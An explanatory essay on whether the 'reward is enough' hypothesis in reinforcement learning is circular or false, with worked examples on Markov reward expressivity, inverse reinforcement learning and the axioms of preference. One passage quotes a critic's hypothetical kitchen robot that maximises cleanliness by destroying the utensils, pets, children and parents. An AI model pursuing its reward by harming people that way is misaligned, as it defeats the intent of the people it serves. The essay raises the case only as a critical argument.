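# Is the "reward is enough" hypothesis unfalsifiable or empirically false?

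## What the hypothesis claims and the two objections to it

The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities that people count as intelligence all serve to maximise a numerical reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed it in *Reward is enough* (2021), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 299, article 103535). All four worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and specialised in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward what to do. They also conjectured that an agent that learned well enough from reward, in a rich enough world, would become generally intelligent.

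Critics responded within weeks with two kinds of objection. The triviality objection is that any behaviour maximises some reward, so the hypothesis rules nothing out. The evidence objection is that the hypothesis is a claim about learning that existing evidence either doesn't support or contradicts. Whether both objections can be right depends on what the hypothesis asserts, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

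### Reward, return and policy in a small example

One example Silver and colleagues use is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the squirrel's brain. Everything else is part of the environment, including the squirrel's own legs and eyes as well as the trees, snow and rival squirrels.

At each time step *t* the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. Its history is the sequence so far, Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. The environment produces the next observation from the history, the action and some randomness. Each observation includes a reward Rₜ, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The return combines these rewards over time. It can be a plain sum or an average per step, but it is often a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, in which a factor γ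 between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A simplified version of the squirrel's life has two steps and uses invented numbers. In autumn, the squirrel finds a nut under one of five trees, each equally likely. It can eat the nut for a reward of 1 or bury it on the spot for a reward of 0. In winter, snow covers the ground, and the squirrel can dig under only one tree. Eating a nut then gives a reward of 3 because the squirrel is hungrier. With γ = 0.9, three policies compare as follows.

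| Policy | Autumn reward | Expected winter reward | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the nut at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bury it, then dig under any tree | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Bury it, then dig where the history records the burial | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds in the given environment. Here it is the policy in the last row, which needs memory because nothing the squirrel can see in winter shows where the nut is. If a winter nut were worth only 1, burying and remembering would return 0.9 while eating at once would still return 1, so the best policy would not need memory. What an agent needs to maximise reward therefore depends on both the reward and the environment.

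Real agents rarely reach the optimum. Silver and colleagues stress that an agent has limited memory and must compute in real time. For example, a lion may attack while its prey is still deciding what to do. Their hypothesis is about agents that collect reward well, whether or not they do so optimally.

### What the 2021 paper proposed

Much research on intelligence had studied abilities separately, each with its own objective. Language research might aim to parse sentences or tag parts of speech, and perception research to recognise objects. Research on social intelligence might aim to find the Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. According to McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, this approach has made great progress in specialised areas but has had great difficulty combining the separate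 abilities.

Silver and colleagues proposed a single objective instead. They hypothesised that an agent's intelligence, along with the abilities that make it up, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They expected a single goal to explain why an ability exists. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because it would otherwise get eaten, whereas the objective of classifying crocodiles correctly specifies only what the ability does. They also expected abilities that develop in the service of one goal to be integrated from the start. Integration had been an unsolved problem for systems assembled from separate parts.

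Silver and colleagues used the board game Go as their main example. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and used different methods for each. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By learning to win, it learned to handle all of these problems, as well as some that nobody had satisfactorily formalised, such as the balance between influence and territory. Silver and colleagues argued that learning from reward in richer environments could likewise produce general intelligence.

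"Reward is enough" also considers alternatives to reward. It argues that learning to predict observations gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from a fixed body of data mainly solves problems already solved in the data. For example, records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show an agent how to build a nut harvester. The paper acknowledges the success of language models, which learn by predicting large amounts of text, but argues that prediction alone is unlikely to produce the full range of language, including its use to influence others in situations that no corpus covers.

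Sutton's older reward hypothesis has a confusingly similar name. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the two hypotheses as closely related, but Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing them. The reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can represent every goal, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

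The difference affects what counts as a refutation. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers proofs that certain tasks, including some risk-averse ones and some with several objectives, cannot be expressed as a scalar Markov reward, meaning a single number that depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Even if the proofs are sound, a reward can still express the squirrel's hunger as a goal, and satisfying that hunger might still take memory and planning. And if rewards could express every goal, it would not follow that pursuing any of them takes intelligence.

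Work on the older reward hypothesis has therefore left the "reward is enough" hypothesis open. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions on goals under which the reward hypothesis holds, and explicitly limits itself to that hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identifies tasks that no Markov reward can capture, and leaves to future work whether reward can induce the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

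### Three claims of rising strength

Silver and colleagues say that abilities "can be understood" as serving reward. They use this rather loose phrase to make at least three claims, some much stronger than others.

The representation claim, the weakest, is that every intelligent behaviour maximises some reward function. Silver and colleagues go further, writing that "In principle, any behaviour can be encoded by maximisation of a reward signal", provided that someone picks the signal for that purpose. For example, an agent could be rewarded for each object it identifies correctly or each grammatical sentence it produces. If a squirrel were rewarded for digging anywhere in winter, whether or not it found a nut, it could forget where it had buried its nut and still behave optimally. Silver and colleagues add that they intend their hypothesis "to be much stronger".

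Silver and colleagues are making the demand claim, that doing well on many simple rewards in rich environments requires the abilities of intelligence. In such environments, they write, "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". Nobody tailors the reward to the ability, because the environment already makes the ability necessary. A squirrel rewarded for eating needs memory to find its cached nuts in winter. It also needs perception to pick out good nuts, planning to choose where to cache them, and some social intelligence to bluff thieves about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need language to predict messes from conversation. Silver and colleagues expect much the same abilities to serve many different rewards, even a reward for collecting round pebbles.

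Learning is one of the abilities that a rich environment is supposed to require. An early human might grow up in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, and hunt or farm. No brain has room for the knowledge needed for all of these lives, so a successful agent must learn much of what it knows from experience. This argument is about what an agent needs in order to succeed, and it leaves open how any agent comes to have the ability to learn.

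The demand claim also varies in strength between passages. Silver and colleagues write "must necessarily" in the introduction but "typically" in the conclusion, and they write that the squirrel and the robot "must presumably" have the abilities listed for them. They describe a rich environment as one comparable in complexity to the natural world, but they give no measure of richness.

The learning claim is the strongest. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from reward, "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence" in complex environments. They reason that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, then any abilities its environment repeatedly demands must ultimately appear in that behaviour.

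That "if" matters because the best policy in an environment can require an ability that a particular learner never acquires. Before it has learned to remember, the squirrel earns 0.54 on average by burying nuts and 1 by eating them. A learner that stuck with whichever action had earned more would stop burying nuts and never find out that burying and remembering together earn 2.7. Silver and colleagues allow for such failures. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency (how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance), and they accept that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. Their supporting cases are Go, chess, Atari video games and robotic grasping, which they acknowledge are all far narrower than animals' environments.

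The co-authors have emphasized different things. In an October 2021 interview, published in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton told the psychologist Stephen Hanson, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He considered how an agent builds its model of the world part of the solution, and therefore outside the paper's scope. That sounds like the demand claim without the learning claim. In TNW's *DeepMind* (2022), Precup said she wanted to test the idea as a hypothesis alongside other methods, and she doubted that reward alone would be enough for general intelligence. Sympathetic readers also add conditions. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) endorses the view but holds that a human-like agent needs a minimal set of functional components, which its designers must build in or the agent must learn.

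### The two objections as a dilemma

Taken together, the triviality objection and the evidence objection make up the following argument.

1. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is either the representation claim or the learning claim.
2. The representation claim is true of any behaviour whatever, intelligent or not.
3. A claim that is true of any behaviour whatever says nothing about intelligence.
4. The evidence refutes the learning claim, or at any rate fails to support it.
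5. Therefore the hypothesis is either empty or false, or at best unsupported.

The triviality objection rests on premises 2 and 3. Mathematical results support premise 2, and Silver and colleagues nearly concede it. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and its argument circular. The AI researcher Samim Winiger (2021) made a related complaint to CNBC, calling the view a "somewhat fringe philosophical position, misleadingly presented as hard science".

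Roitblat also raises the evidence objection. He points out that AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Its designers gave it the rules, a format for board positions and moves, and a method for searching ahead, so its success does not show what reward can do without such help. He argues more generally that reward selects among the actions already available to an agent and cannot create new ones. How much this weakens the learning claim depends on how much design the claim allows. Silver and colleagues accept that agents may need innate knowledge, which in artificial agents comes from the designer.

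Glukhov (2022), a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, also raises the evidence objection in his essay *Reward is not enough*. He writes that a kitchen robot might learn by trial and error what a spotless glass looks like, but only by chance, after many attempts and with a human evaluator constantly present. He also gives two examples from economics: people go on innovating although the typical innovator can expect a negligible reward, and they go on committing crimes although the typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than other work would bring. DeepMind had doubters too. TNW reported that Raia Hadsell, its director of robotics, saw a difficulty in designing any single reward that would lead to general intelligence.

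Glukhov's economic cases are hard to reconcile with the triviality objection. If every behaviour maximises some reward, then so does the criminal's, and no fact about crime could count against the hypothesis. The cases count against it only if we have already fixed the reward as, say, lifetime income. The two objections can therefore both succeed only against different claims, and the argument relies on premise 1 to combine them.

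But premise 1 leaves out the demand claim. This claim goes beyond the representation claim because it concerns rewards that nobody chose with the ability in mind, and because a high return may not require the ability, as when a winter nut is worth no more to the squirrel than an autumn one. It falls short of the learning claim because it describes what a high return requires without predicting anything about a particular learner. To keep the dilemma, a critic would have to show that the demand claim reduces to one of the other two, perhaps because "rich" means only "requiring intelligence". Otherwise, the critic would have to attack the demand claim directly.

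Silver and colleagues wrote that a kitchen robot's behaviour, if it maximises cleanliness, must yield perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. Glukhov attacks this claim. "No, it must not," he replies, because the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Such a robot would not need the social skill to encourage children to be tidier, but it would still need perception to find the things it destroys.

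## Whether any behaviour is optimal for some reward

The triviality objection rests on the premise that every behaviour, intelligent or not, maximises some reward. Two short constructions prove this premise, but both require that the critic be free to choose any reward function after seeing the behaviour. The premise can fail if that choice is restricted.

### Two rewards that fit any policy

Suppose an agent receives the same reward *c* at every step, whatever it does. Every policy then has the same return, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. Under this reward, a squirrel that stores nuts does no better than one that never stores any.

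This is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent maximises from its behaviour. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what people optimise when they ride a bicycle, a skill that is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and called the problem of having so many "degeneracy". Martin, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also lecture slides, notes that a constant reward, the degenerate case, explains any policy and that multiplying a reward by five doesn't change the behaviour it explains. Ng and Russell's heuristic for choosing among the rewards was to pick the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

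A critic can easily find a reward that separates one policy from the rest. For any policy π that gives one definite action for each history, the reward can be 1 when the agent does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, following π returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that deviates at the first step and follows π from then on gets 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A single deviation at the eleventh step lowers the return by only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. No policy can return more than 10, because no step gives a reward above 1, and a policy returns 10 only if it acts as π does in every situation it meets. π is therefore the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

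Skalse and Abate (2024) use the same construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, with rewards of 0 and −1. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every return by 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Following π then returns 0, and deviating at the first step returns −1.

The proof works for any policy π that never randomises, whether it wins at chess or walks into a wall forever. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy. The expected return of a random mixture is an average of the returns of the policies it mixes, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. If the mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock. The same reasoning applies to rewards that depend on the whole history. Random behaviour can tie for best, as it does under a constant reward, but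 it cannot be the only optimum.

### How much information the tailored reward holds

An environment with 100 states and 4 actions illustrates the second construction. Recording a policy that picks one action per state takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits per state, or 200 bits in total.

The tailored reward is a table of 400 entries, one for each pair of state and action. Each state's row contains one 1 and three 0s, so there are four possible rows per state and 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ possible tables. Specifying the reward therefore takes 200 bits, as specifying the policy does. The table contains the same information as the policy, because the 1 in each row marks the action the agent takes in that state. Claiming that the agent maximises this reward only restates what it does in each state.

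A reward of 1 in one particular state and 0 elsewhere is much shorter. Naming one state out of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The agent's policy may still need 200 bits to write down, but most of that information comes from the environment, which determines where each action leads. Martin counts brevity among the advantages of describing behaviour by a reward. The tailored reward lacks this advantage because it is exactly as long as the behaviour it describes.

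A reward copied from a squirrel's movements in one wood also generalises poorly. It favours particular turns at particular places, and those turns don't lead to food in a wood where the nuts lie elsewhere. A reward for eating nuts fits the squirrel's behaviour in both woods, so observing an agent in more than one setting can help to identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They resolve this ambiguity for agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their choices, provided an observer sees the agent pursue the same reward either with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

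### Sets of policies that no Markov reward picks out

The constructions so far fit a reward to one policy. Often several policies are acceptable, and a designer wants a reward that makes all of those policies optimal and no others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues studied this problem and two related ones, in which the designer ranks policies or trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They found that no Markov reward can express some tasks of each kind. Silver's co-authors Precup and Singh also co-wrote this paper.

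One of their examples has only two states, left and right, and two actions, *a* and *b*. The policy *ab* takes *a* on the left and *b* on the right, and the other three policies are named in the same way. The task is to take different actions in the two states, so *ab* and *ba* are acceptable and *aa* and *bb* are not.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agent starts on the left and alternates between the states whatever it does. A Markov reward here consists of four numbers: x_a and x_b for the two actions on the left, and y_a and y_b for the two actions on the right. A policy that takes action *i* on the left and *j* on the right has the return

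V(ij) = (x_i + γy_j) / (1 − γ²).

Adding up the returns in pairs gives

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb),

because each side contains each of the four numbers once. Now suppose that *ab* and *ba* are both optimal, with return M. The left side equals 2M, so the right side does too. Neither V(aa) nor V(bb) can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

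The same argument works without the alternating motion. With a Markov reward and a fully visible state, the best actions in one state do not depend on what the agent did in another, so an agent can follow one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest and remain optimal. Skalse and Abate derive an exact condition from this: a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it can be specified by listing the permitted actions separately for each state. In the two-state example there are 15 non-empty sets of policies but only 3 × 3 = 9 such lists, so for six of the sets no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

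Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The set {*aa*, *ab*, *ba*} then no longer fails, because a reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b* gives each of its policies a positive return and gives *bb* a return of zero. By symmetry, the same holds for the other three sets of three policies, which leaves two failures out of 15: {*ab*, *ba*} and {*aa*, *bb*}. By the equation above, these two pairs have equal total returns, so both members of one cannot beat both members of the other. A larger example of the same kind is the instruction to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is, in a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

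Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds a suitable reward for any finite environment and any set of acceptable policies, if one exists:

1. List the "fringe", which is every policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, compute how often the agent should expect to be in each state, discounting later visits. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
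3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same return, and require every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Make ε as large as possible by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. If ε is positive, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

For the task of taking different actions, the fringe is *aa* and *bb*. Step 3 requires V(aa) + ε ≤ M and V(bb) + ε ≤ M. Adding these gives V(aa) + V(bb) + 2ε ≤ 2M. But V(aa) + V(bb) equals 2M, so ε cannot be positive, and the algorithm correctly reports failure.

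The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, provided that any real number can be used as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that a variant with only finitely many permitted reward values is NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is likely to exist. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

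To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the algorithm on them. The environments were small, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share with a reward was higher under the laxer standard and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The share also depends on how the sets are sampled. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets of them. If the agent can reach every state, only 7⁴ = 2,401 of those sets meet Skalse and Abate's condition.

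In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they moved at right angles to the direction of progress and relied on slips to advance. With a reward built by the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues had expected the faster learning, because the algorithm builds its reward from the set of acceptable policies, which already contains a lot of knowledge. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about rewards built without a known solution.

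A reward that depends on history solves the two-state problem. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous action, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, *ab* and *ba* receive 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a return of 9, while *aa* and *bb* have a return of 0.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate apply a stricter standard. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy and the reward must still steer them towards better ones. Markov rewards fail to meet this standard on most tasks in three classes.

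Tasks with several objectives make up one class. Suppose that an agent has rewards R₁ to R_k and some rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k. The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If a linear quantity depends only on k other linear quantities, it must be a weighted sum of them. Outside degenerate cases, this excludes:

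- maximising the worst of the returns;
- counting how many returns reach a target;
- maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold;
- lexicographic ranking, in which a lower-priority objective matters only to break exact ties on a higher one.

Risk-averse tasks are another class. An agent might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such preferences by applying a concave function, which flattens as its input grows, to the total. With a square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm, or any other standard risk-averse function,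 of another's return.

The theorem includes trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can express any risk attitude because the state determines the full history. Skalse and Abate consider this workaround unsatisfactory because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

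They call the remaining class modal tasks. These concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, as in "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others, so a suitable Markov reward exists. But those states differ between environments, and no single Markov reward expresses a genuinely modal task in all of them.

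These results do not refute the premise that every behaviour maximises some reward. Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" when the task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, because a Markov reward can always express such a task. They also describe existing reinforcement learning algorithms that handle tasks in all three classes without relying on a single Markov reward. Silver and colleagues' definitions let the reward depend on the entire history, so it need not be Markov. They also claimed that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. For the square-root kind, this is true if the reward may depend on history and generally false otherwise.

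### The axioms behind a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences a reward can represent. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories and state five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard conditions for rational choice, and the fifth is new.

| Axiom | What it requires | What failing it looks like |
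|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other | Having no view on whether justice or mercy is better, and not finding them equally good either |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same C, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for banana or chocolate to a coin toss for apple or chocolate |
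| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of C, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step *t* before A and B multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Wanting *b* next after doing *a*, but *a* next after doing *b* |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences satisfy the first four axioms if and only if they rank prospects by the expected value of some utility function *u* on histories. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already yields a reward, the change in utility at each step: r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history *h* followed by the step *t*. If the utility of the history goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2, the rewards are 3 and −1, and their sum is the final utility, 2. However, computing the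 reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

The fifth axiom removes this drawback. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues prove in their Markov Reward Theorem that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks prospects correctly and which satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where *r* is a Markov reward and γ is a discount that may vary from step to step. The empty history has utility 0, and the reward is unique except for its scale.

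The task of taking different actions violates the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to reduce a preference to indifference but not to reverse it. In this task, the designer prefers *b* on the right after *a* on the left, but prefers *a* on the right after *b* on the left.

Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which the designer wants the agent to take a particular action in a state it never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption rather than by an axiom. They assume that preferences are about histories, and the two policies produce identical histories.

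A constraint can break independence. Suppose an autonomous taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected change in battery charge at or above zero. Trip A earns 1 and leaves the charge unchanged. Trip B earns 4 but uses one unit of charge, so the constraint forbids it and A is better. Trip C earns nothing and adds one unit of charge. An equal chance of A or C earns 0.5 on average. An equal chance of B or C earns 2 on average and meets the constraint, so it is better, which reverses the ranking. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

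Risk aversion can violate more than one of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a first reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, with a penalty for variance in the total. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. Choosing the opposite is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent must remember the first reward to do so. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom and fix it by including the first reward in the state.

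That repair makes the right policy optimal but does not reproduce the whole ranking. With a penalty of 3, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. This violates independence, so no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, ranks all prospects as the variance penalty does. The square-root preference satisfies the first four axioms and does not have this problem.

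Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Their theorem applies to people's goals only if people can state them consistently, and it does not show how often they can.

### Rewards with several components

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents need a vector of rewards, one for each objective, because a single number limits the trade-offs an agent can make. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises are not optimal under any weighting.

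For example, suppose an animal can choose among three ways of life, with returns in food and water of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and only the last keeps it alive. Give food and water non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, not both zero. The three options then score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4(w₁ + w₂). The larger of the first two scores is at least their average, 5(w₁ + w₂), so one of the extreme options always beats the balanced one. Negative weights can select (4, 4), but only because they count food and water as harms, and they would favour (0, 0) even more.

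A scalar reward that depends on the whole history avoids this difficulty. For example, the animal could receive a reward at the end of its life equal to the smaller of its two totals. The extreme options would then receive a reward of 0 and the balanced one a reward of 4. The argument therefore counts only against scalar rewards that add up objectives with fixed weights.

It also matters whether one averages before or after taking the minimum. An animal that tosses a coin between the extremes gets (5, 5) on average, and the minimum of 5 beats 4. But in any one life the animal has no food or no water, so its end-of-life reward is always 0. Maximising the worst average return, as in one of Skalse and Abate's objectives, is therefore a different goal, and it breaks independence. Both extremes are worth 0, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be worth the same as (0, 10) alone.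 Since the toss instead raises the worst average to 5, no scalar reward on histories can reproduce this ranking.

No scalar reward can represent lexicographic preferences either. Suppose that safety always comes before food, and write each outcome as (safety, food). Then (1, 0) is better than (0, 1), which is better than (0, 0). Continuity requires some probability *p* at which a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability *p* and (0, 0) otherwise is exactly as good as (0, 1). The gamble's expected safety is *p*, so it is better than (0, 1) if *p* is positive, however small, and worse if *p* is 0. Since no probability makes them equally good, no utility function represents these preferences, and neither does any reward, even one defined on whole histories. Giving safety a very large weight *W* only approximates them, because it ranks the gamble below (0, 1) whenever *p* is less than 1/*W*.

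These failures concern rankings of options. If an animal with lexicographic preferences settles on one policy and never randomises, that policy is still the only optimum under the tailored reward, which gives 1 for the actions the policy chooses and 0 for all others.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general, because a scalar reward is a vector with one component. This is true of the signal the agent receives, but the agent must still choose one action, and if its choices satisfy the first four axioms, they maximise the expectation of a single number anyway.

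Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate signals help an agent adapt to change. An agent that sees food and water separately can learn about both and switch quickly when water becomes scarce, while one that sees only their total cannot tell which it received. Separate signals do help the agent learn, but they do not affect whether some scalar reward fits its behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues concede that knowledge, learning and imitation can develop under a scalar reward. They also cite the several drives of living organisms, but that is a claim about how animals work, not about what a reward can express.

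### Which rewards the representation claim allows

The representation claim is either trivial or false, depending on which reward functions it allows and whether a policy that ties with others for the highest reward counts as optimal. The table treats policies as the same if they differ only in situations that never arise.

| Rewards allowed | Policies that are optimal for some allowed reward | Policies that are the only optimum for some allowed reward |
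|---|---|---|
| Any function of the whole history | All | All that never randomise |
| Any Markov reward | All | Only those that never randomise and always do the same thing in the same state |
| One reward fixed in advance, such as nuts eaten | Only those that collect the most nuts possible | At most one |

If we can choose the reward freely, the critics are right that every policy is optimal for some reward. We therefore can't infer anything about a policy's intelligence from the fact that such a reward exists.

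If the reward must be Markov and the behaviour must be the only optimal one, the claim is false even for ordinary behaviour. Suppose a squirrel leaves its nest each day, alternating between an oak and a pond, and the state records only its location. Any Markov reward that makes this routine optimal makes both destinations optimal choices at the nest, so always going to the pond would be equally good. If the state also records yesterday's destination, a Markov reward can make the routine uniquely optimal. But if the state may include whatever the behaviour requires, the same is true of any deterministic policy, and the claim becomes trivial again.

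A limit on the length of the reward's description is harder to get around. At most 2⁵⁰ rewards have a description of exactly 50 bits in any fixed notation, and each has at most one uniquely optimal policy. The environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 2²⁰⁰ deterministic policies that depend only on the state, so at most one in 2¹⁵⁰ of them can be uniquely optimal for such a reward. This bound applies only when ties are excluded, because a constant reward has a very short description and makes every policy optimal.

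## Whether the hypothesis is circular or untestable

Herbert Roitblat's version of the triviality objection, in TechTalks, does not depend on tailoring a reward to a behaviour. He argues that the definitions in "Reward is enough" guarantee its conclusion whatever the reward is. He reduces its argument to three propositions:

1. Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
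3. An agent succeeds at its goals to the extent that it maximises reward.

Using propositions 2 and 3 to replace "intelligence" in proposition 1 gives "maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward", which nobody could deny. Roitblat compares this to explaining wealth by the accumulation of money and then defining wealth as accumulated money. Such an account doesn't explain how to accumulate money or why anyone should want to.

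### How far the circle extends

Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as "a flexible ability to achieve goals" and represent goals by cumulative reward. If they had claimed only that agents that maximise reward are intelligent in this sense, the hypothesis would be circular.

The hypothesis also covers the abilities associated with intelligence, though, and "Reward is enough" defines several of these without mentioning reward. It defines knowledge as information inside the agent, and social intelligence as the ability to understand other agents and interact effectively with them. Under these definitions, the hypothesis implies, for example, that a squirrel that lives on buried nuts through a snowy winter must hold information about where the nuts are. A squirrel that stayed well fed on buried nuts without that information would show this to be false.

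The claim about general intelligence isn't circular either. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts, and they claim that a single reward in a single complex environment can produce it. A chess program achieves only one goal, so this claim isn't true by definition. Roitblat asks how wide the variety of goals must be, and the paper gives no figure, which makes the claim vague but not circular.

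Some of the paper's wording still makes the hypothesis sound circular. After giving the usual definition of an ability, Silver and colleagues often propose that it may "instead be understood as, and implemented by," maximising reward. If "understood as" redefines social intelligence as maximising reward among other agents, then the claim that maximising reward produces social intelligence is circular. The claim is informative only if we keep the usual definition and read the phrase as describing what produces the ability.

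### Opium, reinforcers and spandrels

Roitblat supports his charge with comparisons from literature, psychology and biology. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a bachelor of medicine says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. This explanation names the property without explaining it, because the only sign of the virtue is that people fall asleep.

A tailored reward has the same defect. Explaining a squirrel's digging by a reward for digging is as empty as the bachelor's explanation if the digging is the only evidence for the reward. Hunger is different because an observer can record when a squirrel last ate without watching how it searches for food. The hunger explanation also implies that a squirrel has little reason to remember where it buried its nuts in a wood with plenty of food all winter, and this could turn out to be false. Molière's joke therefore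 applies to the representation claim but not to the demand claim.

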